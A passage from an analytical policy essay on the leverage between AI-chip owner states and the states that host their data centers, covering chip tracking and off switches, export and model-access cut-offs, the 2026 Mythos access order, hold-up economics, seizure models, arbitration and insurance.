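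The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former chip designer, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). They put nothing in writing. The bill was then one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman agreed on December 3 to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, but Congress had yet to pass the package.

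Run permissions are further off. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. He earlier told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. For now, a host that seized a cluster could expect the chips to keep working.

### A switch in the owner's hands

A remote off switch would protect the owner's chips, but it could also make the host trust the owner less. Nvidia's post compares such a switch to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. If a host had built its public services around a cluster, the owner could disrupt those services by switching off the chips.

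Suppose the owner would gain 40 by breaking its promise to the host but lose 80 if the host seized the cluster, and the host would lose 20 through retaliation for the seizure. If the host valued the working chips at 50, it would gain 30 by seizing them, so the owner should expect it to respond to a breach and would do better to keep its promise. Now suppose a switch left the chips worth only 5 to the host. The host would lose 15 by seizing them, and the owner might break its promise, expecting no response. The host could still cut the power, which would hurt the owner just as much, but the host would gain nothing by it.

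The problem is worse when the host's own companies have bought the chips, as Humain plans to do in Saudi Arabia. In that case, an off switch would protect no American-owned hardware and would only give Washington a way to stop machines that Saudi buyers had paid for.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do. Leaving the switch out of the chips would give the host such a guarantee. A compromise might be to give the chips permission to run for a year. A host that fell out with the owner would then have time to find other suppliers, but a host that seized the site could also use it for up to a year. Stopping the chips could also require both governments' approval. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses programmable devices that could enforce rules agreed among several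 countries, but these are still only a proposal.

### What the owner could replace

The owner's loss depends on how much of the missing work its companies can do elsewhere. Consider a company with 900 MW of capacity at home and 100 MW in the host state. If 12% of its home capacity is idle, it can move all of the foreign site's work home. If only 5% is idle, it can move 45 MW of the work and loses the revenue from the remaining 55 MW, or about $110 million a month at the rate of the illustrative site. Over 18 months of rebuilding, it would lose almost $2 billion in revenue, plus the equipment if the host kept it.

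Rebuilding could take longer than that. Brookings reports that getting power and a grid connection takes years in some parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest in the world. Some counties have temporarily banned new data centers, and several states are considering similar bans. Developers can avoid the wait for the grid by building their own power plants next to the site, but these need gas turbines, which are in short supply.

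The damage from a shutdown also depends on the type of work the site does. A company can divide inference among many sites, so it could serve Gulf customers from Europe with somewhat longer delays. If the site mainly served local people, a shutdown would also hurt the host's economy. A training run is harder to move because it needs one very large cluster. Developers save copies of a model during training, and if a recent copy exists outside the host state, they lose only the progress made since it was saved. But to resume training they need another cluster of similar size, and any company that has one is probably using it. Losing a training site might therefore delay the next model by months, and a government worried about a race with China could care more about that delay than about lost revenue.

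### How much leverage hosts could gain

Brookings warned in August 2026 that hosts could use their "structural leverage" in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. It compared the danger to American dependence on Taiwan's chip factories, but called the analogy imperfect and thought AI data centers were unlikely to become as concentrated. It worried specifically that large training clusters, which are slow to rebuild, might end up in a few foreign places that Washington would then feel obliged to defend.

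Current figures don't show dependence on that scale. About 72% of AI compute is in the United States, and only 18% is outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate about half of that 18%, in line with the share by value that Richardson and colleagues found for foreign data center projects, they have about 9% of the world's AI compute exposed to foreign hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Since about 82% of AI compute is in the two countries, this suggests that they control another 8% or so elsewhere. The sources measure different things, so the agreement between the two estimates may be partly luck.

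If the 9% figure is about right, American companies could replace all of their foreign capacity by freeing up an eighth of the compute at home. A single host with 1% of the world's compute could take away compute equal to about 1.4% of American domestic capacity. That would hurt the companies involved but give the host little influence over Washington. The American share of new compute has also been rising, so for now the trend runs against Brookings's scenario.

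However, national totals can hide a dangerous concentration of compute at one site. Just Security calculated in 2025 that the planned Abu Dhabi campus could eventually house 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major project announced by then. It also quoted an unnamed American official who said the most powerful training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE. If so, the UAE could interrupt a training run too large for any single American site to take over, even if most of the world's AI compute were still in the United States.

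## What could the owner state withhold from the host?

A host that seized a cluster could probably keep it running for years, but it could not buy the next generation of chips without American permission. The owner state's power over a host comes mostly from its control of future deliveries. How much a cut-off would hurt the host therefore depends on how soon it needs the next delivery and where else it could get one.

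*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the legal powers the US government could use to impose a cut-off. The Commerce Department can use export controls to keep American technology from a particular country, use or type of user, and it can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice." The Treasury Department can impose sanctions that make it illegal for American companies to do business with a named person or organization, regardless of existing contracts.

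### How quickly each measure would hurt

Refusing or revoking chip licences stops new shipments at once but leaves the installed chips working. Operators replace servers every three to six years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. In the table, a hypothetical host adds 100 MW of new chips every year and retires each batch after four years, but the supply stops after the second batch.

| Year after the cut-off | Planned capacity | Remaining capacity | Shortfall |
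|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 400 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 3 | 400 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| 4 | 400 MW | 0 MW | 400 MW |

A host counting on growth would feel the loss in the first year, while one content with 200 MW would have two years to find another supplier, or longer if it kept its old chips running. The figures understate the shortfall because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

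Withholding spare parts would add little, because so few chips fail each year. Withdrawing software support would do more harm over time, as security flaws went unrepaired. Washington has sometimes softened this effect. According to Chavez, it let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, receive updates for a while after banning the program, and licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running. American cloud companies also offer some protection against a cut-off. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service, and Google sells a cloud that can run without an outside connection. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cut-off but not prevent it.

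Access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers can end within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Late that night, the company announced that it had cut off all its customers.

A freeze on the host's investments in the United States would be just as fast. Gulf governments have large holdings there, and the UAE has pledged to match its data centers at home with investment in American ones. A freeze would keep the money from the host without giving it to the owner state, so Washington would have little reason to invent a breach. The threat alone may be enough against a weak target. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. Chavez recounts that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against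 a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never completed the measure. A state with oil revenue could hold out far longer, and other governments might respond by moving their own money out of the United States.

### When dependence gives leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), partly through Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, only Bulgaria would have suffered badly. Hirschman argued that a country has more influence over a trading partner the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be for the partner to replace those gains.

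In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call a country sensitive if a disruption hurts it before it has had time to adjust, and vulnerable if the disruption still hurts after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo. If one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost, only the other is vulnerable. When two countries depend on each other, the less dependent one has a bargaining advantage.

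A cut-off would therefore lose the host the difference in value between its current supplies and its best alternative. The host in the earlier example could gain 40 by breaking its promise. Suppose American supplies are worth 100 to it, and Chinese supplies would be worth 50. The host would lose 50 in a cut-off, which is more than it could gain, so it would do better to keep its promise. If the Chinese supplies were worth 70 instead, it would lose only 30 and would do better to break its promise, even though the American supplies were as good as before.

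Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send each other payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or gather information from the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. Nvidia and the big American cloud companies are hubs of this kind. Chavez similarly distinguishes Washington's "kill switch" from its "long arm," such as the CLOUD Act, which lets the US government compel American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Using the first power limits the second, because a government that cuts a customer off also stops learning from its data.

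Some partners can hurt the United States in return. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs. It advises them not to threaten to withhold these, but says that mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. The Gulf states have no comparable place in chip production, so they would have to rely on their money, energy and the clusters on their soil.

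### The alternatives in late 2026

China is the obvious alternative supplier of chips, but it seems to have few to spare. Chinese companies rely on many smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic ones don't meet their needs. Beijing could still export some chips for political reasons, and these might be enough for a host with modest plans, but China probably couldn't supply a host that wanted several hundred thousand advanced chips.

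Other countries are not close to filling the gap. Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile chips together, support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and design their own chips for running models. It concludes that these steps would not close the gap at the frontier, but might prevent any single supplier or government from halting the most important projects.

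Models are easier to replace. Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, as with chips already installed. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would match its Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has an interest in urgency, but its forecast suggests that a refusal would deny a host such abilities for months rather than years.

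Home-grown models have advanced too. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings. Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra project is developing models for robots and factories with money from 44 companies and organizations. It plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Japan would still depend on Washington for chips even if it owned the models.

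The owner state's fastest measure is the easiest to get around, while the one with no good substitute takes years to have its full effect. A host with a large cluster already running could replace an American model with a Chinese one for most ordinary work. Computer security is an exception, because a defender whose model is six months behind may face attackers who have the newer one.

### Who received the Mythos models

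So many governments wanted Mythos for security reasons. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to find software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Governments outside the program had reason to fear that somebody else would find the flaws in their banks' software before they did.

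Anthropic made the early decisions. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* reported that the company refused a representative of a Chinese think tank who asked for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The European Union also had to wait. In May its officials were pressing for access, and Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on Mythos, citing the short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, promised to obtain access "if needed" once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, so one American company's refusal did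 not leave Europe without an alternative.

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company chose organizations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Digital Today, citing the Financial Times, listed 14 countries added in the expansion, including Japan, South Korea, India, France and Germany, as well as NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. No Gulf state was on the list. ENISA had been invited but did not yet have access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still negotiating the terms.

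The White House intervened in decisions about who could have access. In late April it opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). In June it ordered Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Korea's three big operators had all denied involvement. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that Anthropic had submitted 111 organizations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the authorities, who found the Korean company while checking the additions.

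The June 12 order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards and Anthropic declined to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this claim to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to find several software flaws. Anthropic says other models it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere.

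The Commerce Department restored access to American organizations first, allowing more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that foreign governments had no date for regaining access. The department lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models for testing, quick reports of security problems and some of its computing power for research. Washington therefore won concessions from an American company, not from the foreign customers who had also lost access.

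Lifting the controls did not restore Mythos to everyone. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, only certain American organizations could use it, while the company discussed wider access with the government. tbreak (2026), a technology site, found that customers in the UAE could buy the public version, Fable 5.1, but the site could not confirm that anyone there had access to Mythos 5.1. A country may therefore host one of the largest American clusters without any right to use the most capable American models.

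### What foreign governments did about it

Many European politicians described the June order as proof that Washington could cut them off. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany who wanted more computing power or more capable models under their own control. One German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling compute with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The law professor Christakis disagreed with this "kill switch" reading, arguing that the order was not aimed at Europe or any other ally.

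An untargeted order is a poor way to enforce promises, even if Christakis is right about the motive. The removal of SK Telecom at least followed an accusation against a particular company. The June order took the models away from allied hospitals and researchers whom nobody had accused of anything, so the only change it gave them reason to make was to depend less on American models.

Most governments nevertheless asked for better access rather than trying to end their dependence. Chavez reports that leaders of some G7 countries discussed a way for trusted partners to regain access to the models. In the last week of June, while the controls were still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should take part in setting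 controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed." In Keohane and Nye's terms, these governments acted as though they were vulnerable as well as sensitive.

### Why cut-offs lose force

American companies resist cut-offs because they lose sales. Anthropic obeyed the June order but objected publicly, arguing that the same standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter against the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The government reversed itself after 18 days. It is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered, since Anthropic had also built a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Washington had also backed down in 2025 after requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China. A host that expects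 the owner's companies to win such arguments will take threats of a cut-off less seriously.

Customers can also prepare for the next cut-off. Suppose a cut-off would cost a customer 100, but only 30 if it kept a backup system that costs 10 a year. The backup is worth buying if the customer puts the chance of a cut-off above about 14% a year. A customer that put the chance at 5% would not buy it. If one cut-off raised that estimate to 20%, the customer would buy the backup, and the next cut-off would cost it 30 instead of 100. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the June order might lead foreign buyers to expect more cut-offs and prepare for them.

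So far Europe has done more planning than building. On June 3, before the order, the Commission proposed laws that aim to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. But when it invited bids for large AI computing sites on July 30, it offered up to €10 billion of public money, which Brookings considers a step down from its early 2025 plans. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Chavez adds that even a European-owned cloud may run on American chips and software. For now, Washington's use of models as leverage has probably weakened that leverage more than it has weakened its hold over chips.

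Washington can also use other states' dependence on it in one area to discourage them from becoming independent in another. Brookings expects that it might respond to an independent effort by middle powers with stricter conditions on chip licences or pressure through military ties. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that described Pax Silica membership as incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

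### Who can cut the supply

Several parties could have stopped a foreign customer from using Mythos in 2026, and they disagreed. Anthropic chose the first partners. The White House opposed some additions and removed a company that Anthropic had admitted. Around the same time, the National Security Agency was using the model while the Pentagon opposed it, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The president signed an order that made government testing of new models voluntary and avoided licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed licences. Companies can also act without a government order, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites.

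Congress could restrict chip exports that the administration wants to allow. The chip bills that senators want to attach to the annual defense bill would impose conditions on exports regardless of what the president had promised a particular buyer. A new president can also undo a predecessor's promises. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

In the American system for chips and models, any one of several decision-makers can mostly stop the supply on its own, which makes a promise of supply less believable. Divided power can make a promise more believable if several people must agree before anyone can break it. If the company, the administration and Congress each had a 10% chance of stopping the supply in a given year, independently of the others, the supply would have a 73% chance of lasting the year and only a 28% chance of lasting four years, the life of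 a batch of chips in the earlier example. With a single decision-maker, the chance of lasting four years would be 66%. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but when an official promises a host continued supply, the host has to consider the chance that any of the three will stop it.

The UAE has the strongest assurance so far. The Trump administration promised it continued access to American chips as long as it met the agreed security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called that promise "ironclad." Chavez notes that the promise is not a law, but he thinks breaking it publicly without good reason would do Washington some harm. He would go further and allow cut-offs of trusted partners only for listed offenses, such as diverting technology or stealing model weights. The partner would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in emergencies. Hospitals and other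 essential services would keep their AI systems even during a full cut-off. Chavez would test these rules in individual export deals and then have Congress write them into law, because the powers they restrain rest on permanent laws, while any administration can withdraw a promise made only by executive order.

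## Who gains bargaining power once the chips are installed?

A company that hasn't yet built its data center can make countries compete for the project. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the UAE's advantage over the United States is roughly $350 million for a 100 MW site. The UAE could charge about that much extra for land, power and permits before the company would do better at home. The 2026 war with Iran may have erased that advantage. If the war delayed construction by six months and made building and insurance more expensive, an Emirati site would be worth about 1.7% less than an American one, and the UAE would have to offer about $170 million in concessions to attract the project.

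Once the chips are running, moving elsewhere can cost the company far more than $350 million, so the host can demand a larger share of the earnings. Economists call this hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot cheaply undo.

### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with the example of a printing press leased to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out at another $4,000 a day. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth only about $1,000 a day. The installed press therefore earns $3,000 a day more than its running costs and its value elsewhere combined, and this surplus is called its quasi-rent.

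How much of the quasi-rent the publisher can take depends on who else wants the press. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day, the first can plead hard times and push the price down almost to that level, gaining nearly $2,000 a day. If there is no second publisher, it can take almost the whole quasi-rent of $3,000 a day. The owner will keep printing at the lower price because stopping would not recover the money spent on the press.

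The owner of the press can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper due out tomorrow can't wait for another press, so the owner can claim a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers, who can wait for a printer in another city, usually don't. An AI company with spare capacity in several countries likewise has less to fear from any one host.

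A contract gives only partial protection, even if a court would enforce it, because lawsuits take time and either side may give in to avoid a long interruption. Klein and colleagues expect businesses that fear hold-up to pay for standby equipment and to avoid investments that tie them to one partner. The problem mostly disappears if one company owns both assets. A company can't buy a government, but a joint venture with a national champion such as G42 may be the closest substitute for common ownership.

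### Mines and factories

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem for foreign investors in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which he called the obsolescing bargain. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a mining company starts in a strong position because it could invest elsewhere and has skills that the host lacks. After digging the mine, the company can't move it. Local firms learn the business, and the original terms begin to look too generous, especially if the mine is more profitable than expected. The government then raises taxes or takes over the mine.

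Rich countries also change the terms. Britain raised its basic tax rate in the North Sea from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall, 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*). Some companies have protected themselves better than others. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country, and it received nearly full compensation. Its competitor Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

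*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. It did not find the steady shift of power toward the host that others had found in mining and oil. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature. Where the technology kept changing and companies spread their production across many countries, the companies' terms worsened very slowly, and their power could even grow. Oil companies also regained some power when drilling moved into deep water and became more difficult.

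The Mexican government's bargaining position with foreign carmakers was strongest before they entered the country. Once they were there, local suppliers and dealers depended on them and had reason to take their side.

Kobrin judged bargaining power by how much of each subsidiary the American parent owned, so his measure would miss a host that left ownership alone and raised taxes. Thomas and Worrall thought that manufacturers' terms also tended to shift in the host's favor, and that only especially strong opposing forces could prevent this.

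### Which pattern AI clusters follow

An AI data center is partly like a mine and partly like a high-technology factory. The company can't move the buildings, but it can move the computing equipment, which makes up about four-fifths of the capital cost. Unlike copper in the ground, this equipment ages quickly, so the host needs the company to invest again every three to six years to keep the site competitive. Each time, the company can decide how much to risk.

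Eden (2000) recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* that by 1998, Vernon saw governments asking their foreign investors, "What have you done for me lately?" An AI company can answer by offering a new generation of chips, which makes clusters more like Kobrin's fast-changing industries than like mines. If chips stopped improving and servers stayed useful for ten years, the company would have less to offer and the host would gain bargaining power.

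Even with fast progress, bargaining power shifts within each generation of chips. The host is strongest just after a delivery, when the company has the most to lose, and weakest when the chips are nearly obsolete and the host is waiting for the company to order more. Bargaining power also depends on what the site does. If it runs software for the host's banks and hospitals, they will object to any interruption, much as Mexican suppliers supported the carmakers. If it only trains models for use in other countries, the company has few local allies.

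### What a host could extract from a 100 MW site

As with the printing press, the company's alternatives limit how much the host can take. Consider a 100 MW site whose chips have two years of useful life left. The site first earned about $200 million a month in revenue, as in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but newer chips have since pushed down rental prices. Suppose revenue will average $150 million a month from now on, and the site costs $20 million a month to run. The company would then earn an operating surplus of $3.1 billion over the two years. Suppose also that moving the chips would cost $100 million and that space in another data center would cost an extra $15 million a month. All these numbers except the starting revenue are illustrative.

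| Company's alternative to staying | What it would lose by leaving |
|---|---|
| Move the chips and restart after 3 months | $0.8 billion |
| Move the chips and restart after 12 months | $1.8 billion |
| Abandon the chips because the host won't release them | $3.1 billion |

The host could demand almost the amount in the right-hand column before the company would prefer to leave. If the company is allowed to take the chips with it, the limit is roughly the cost of moving them plus the earnings lost during the move. If the host blocks their removal, it can demand nearly the whole operating surplus.

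The table also shows how much the company's bargaining power depends on having another place to put the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new American data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. If a company had no spare space, its chips would be due for replacement by the time it had a building for them, so a ban on removing them would add almost nothing to the host's power. The company could try to sell the chips, but buyers short of electricity couldn't use them either.

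Delay costs a company much more once it has bought the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would reduce the value of a new 100 MW site by about $550 million. That figure is fairly low because a developer that is running late usually buys its chips later too. When a working site stands idle, its chips keep aging, and the lost revenue would exceed $550 million in about three months.

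A host could gain a lot without threatening to close the site. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the lifetime value of an American site by $441 million, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even at the lowest relocation cost in the table, a company would do better to pay the higher price than to move.

The company can sometimes hold up the host as well. If the host has built a power plant and transmission lines that have no other large customer, it is in the same position as the press owner. When the chips are due for replacement, the company can ask for cheaper electricity and might threaten to install the next set in another country.

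### When a host would seize the chips

The host could also seize the chips themselves, but it would then lose whatever it expected to earn from future deliveries. We can compare the two amounts with a simple model. Suppose the owner's companies deliver a batch of chips worth F each year, and each batch loses a fifth of its original value per year until it is worthless after five. Just after a delivery, the five batches in place are worth F, 0.8F, 0.6F, 0.4F and 0.2F, or 3F in total. Just before the next delivery, they are worth 2F. On average, a host that seized the chips would get equipment worth 2.5F.

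Now suppose that the host gains 0.3F a year in taxes, fees and other benefits, and would lose this income forever if it seized the chips. The income's value today depends on how patient the host is. At a discount rate of 10%, the host values $1.10 next year the same as $1 now, and the income is worth 3F. This is more than 2.5F, so the host honors the agreement. At a discount rate of 20%, the income is worth only 1.5F, so the host seizes the chips. A government that fears losing power within a few years may well be this impatient.

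The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Assumption | Gain from seizure | Host seizes if its discount rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2.5F | 12% |
| Seized chips keep 40% of their value | 1F | 30% |
| Chips age over three years instead of five | 1.5F | 20% |
| Hosting brings 0.2F a year instead of 0.3F | 2.5F | 8% |

If seized chips keep only 40% of their value, perhaps because customers leave and the host can't run the site well, both the patient host and the impatient one honor the agreement. Seizure is also less attractive if the chips age faster. It is more attractive if the host benefits less from hosting, and at 0.2F a year even the patient host would seize the chips. A company that negotiates very low taxes and fees may therefore increase the risk that its chips are seized.

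Growth makes agreements safer while it lasts. If deliveries and the host's income both grow by 10% a year, the impatient host's future income is worth about 3.3F, where F is now this year's delivery. The installed chips are worth only about 2.2F, so the host would honor the agreement. If growth stopped unexpectedly, the same host would be back in the basic case and would do better to seize the chips. A slump in AI investment could therefore endanger clusters abroad even if nothing had changed between the two governments.

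The host also risks the company leaving first. If the company has a 10% chance each year of taking its chips home, the patient host's future income is worth only 1.35F, so it would seize the chips now. A host that could stop the chips from leaving would have less reason to hurry, because it could still seize them if deliveries ended. A ban on removing chips makes hold-up more profitable, as in the 100 MW example, but it may make sudden seizure less likely.

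The model leaves out other punishments that would make seizure less attractive, such as a freeze on the host's foreign investments. It also leaves out any military value of the chips. A host that urgently wanted computing power for a war might pay far more than the market price.

### Why agreements start small

Thomas and Worrall (1994) worked out what an investor should do when no court can stop the host from taking everything. In their model, a foreign company decides each year how much to invest. After seeing the output, the host can either keep its agreed share or confiscate all of it. If it confiscates, the company never invests there again. The relationship must have no known end, because the host would confiscate in the final year and the company, expecting this, would not invest.

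The host honors the agreement only if the payments it expects are worth more to it than the output it could take today. The company does better by postponing those payments than by keeping its investment small forever and paying the host a steady share. As the promised payments get closer, the host has more to lose from a breach, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts below the most profitable level and rises in steps, and in the simplest version of the model it never falls. The host receives nothing until shortly before investment reaches its highest level.

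Thomas and Worrall give an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. Output is zero in a bad year and four times the square root of the investment in a good one, so the most profitable investment is 1. If both sides value next year's money at seven-eighths of this year's, their formulas give a starting investment of about 0.26. Investment rises to 0.43 after the first good year, 0.71 after the second and 1 after the third, and stays the same after a bad year. The host gets its first payment in the third good year. If both sides valued next year's money at less than two-thirds of this year's, investment would never reach 1.

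For AI chips, Thomas and Worrall's result suggests a small first shipment followed by larger ones, with most of the host's benefits coming late. Chip deliveries to the Gulf also come in stages. Schelling recommended instalments to limit each side's risk, and Thomas and Worrall add a reason for them to grow. Their result also makes the obsolescing bargain look less like a betrayal, because the host's share can rise under terms both sides accepted at the start.

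Imperial Oil used this strategy at its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada. It cancelled the project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program, and later resumed it in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

An AI company may find it hard to start small, because that means leaving part of the site unused for years. A company racing its competitors may prefer to install everything at once and accept the risk.

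The company's threat never to return is also doubtful. If a host seized a cluster and then offered excellent terms for a new one, both sides might gain by starting again. A host that expects this has less to fear from breaking the agreement. When Thomas and Worrall allowed for such a fresh start, cooperation required more patience. In another simple example, investment could reach the most profitable level only if both sides valued next year's dollar at 71 cents or more, compared with 50 cents when the company could commit to staying away.

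### Arbitration

Many governments have signed treaties that protect each other's investors. These treaties usually let a company bring a claim against the host state before international arbitrators instead of the host's courts. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that such a treaty can solve the hold-up problem by restricting the host's ability to change the terms. But Eden reports that Vernon considered investment treaties fragile and easy to breach.

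In the seizure model, suppose arbitrators order the host to pay the full value of the chips, 2.5F, four years after it seizes them. At a discount rate of 20%, the impatient host would value that payment at only 1.2F at the time of seizure. If it were certain to pay, it would gain only 1.3F by seizing the chips, less than the 1.5F it would lose, so it would honor the agreement. But it would still seize them if it thought the chance of having to pay was below about 83%.

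A determined government could often expect better odds than that. Thomas and Worrall point out that the World Bank's center for investment disputes issues binding judgments but can't make a host pay more than it is willing to. Creditors can sometimes go after a state's commercial property abroad, so arbitration should have more force against a Gulf state with large foreign investments than against a poor country with few. Even then, the company would only get money, and by the time it arrived, the chips would be almost obsolete and a competitor might have trained several new models.

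Arbitration gives a company less protection against small demands. A company losing nearly $200 million a month might pay $100 million to end a shutdown even if it were sure to win its case four years later. It might also struggle to prove that a higher electricity price or a slow inspection broke the treaty.

*Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada paper using worldwide data on expropriations from 1990 to 2014, links stronger legal protection for foreign investors to a higher likelihood of expropriation where people perceived the government as highly corrupt. There was no such link elsewhere. The link is only a correlation, but it is a reason to look at the host government as well as the treaty.

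The owner state can add its own penalties, though they may backfire. In 1962, Congress required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and failed to meet its international obligations within six months. The United States invoked the law only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over the oil distribution facilities of three companies. Thomas and Worrall recount that Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the others, since its aid was already gone and it had nothing more to lose.

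### Insurance

Political-risk insurance pays an investor whose property a government has seized, but it doesn't make the property less attractive to the government. It affects the host mainly through the insurer, which usually takes over the investor's claim and may be harder to refuse than a single company. Developing countries contribute to MIGA, the World Bank's insurance agency, so a host that seizes property it insures may face some pressure from its peers. Thomas and Worrall nevertheless expected the effect to be marginal.

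Insurance can also make investors less careful. Vernon worried that MIGA and OPIC, a former US government agency, were encouraging companies to invest too quickly in Asia and exposing them to another round of obsolescing bargains.

How well a cluster works as a hostage depends heavily on who insures it. A company with full private insurance would lose little if the host seized its cluster, so the threat of seizure would put less pressure on it. If the US government were the insurer, the cluster would be a better hostage for American promises, because the government would bear the loss if it broke a promise and the host seized the cluster in response.

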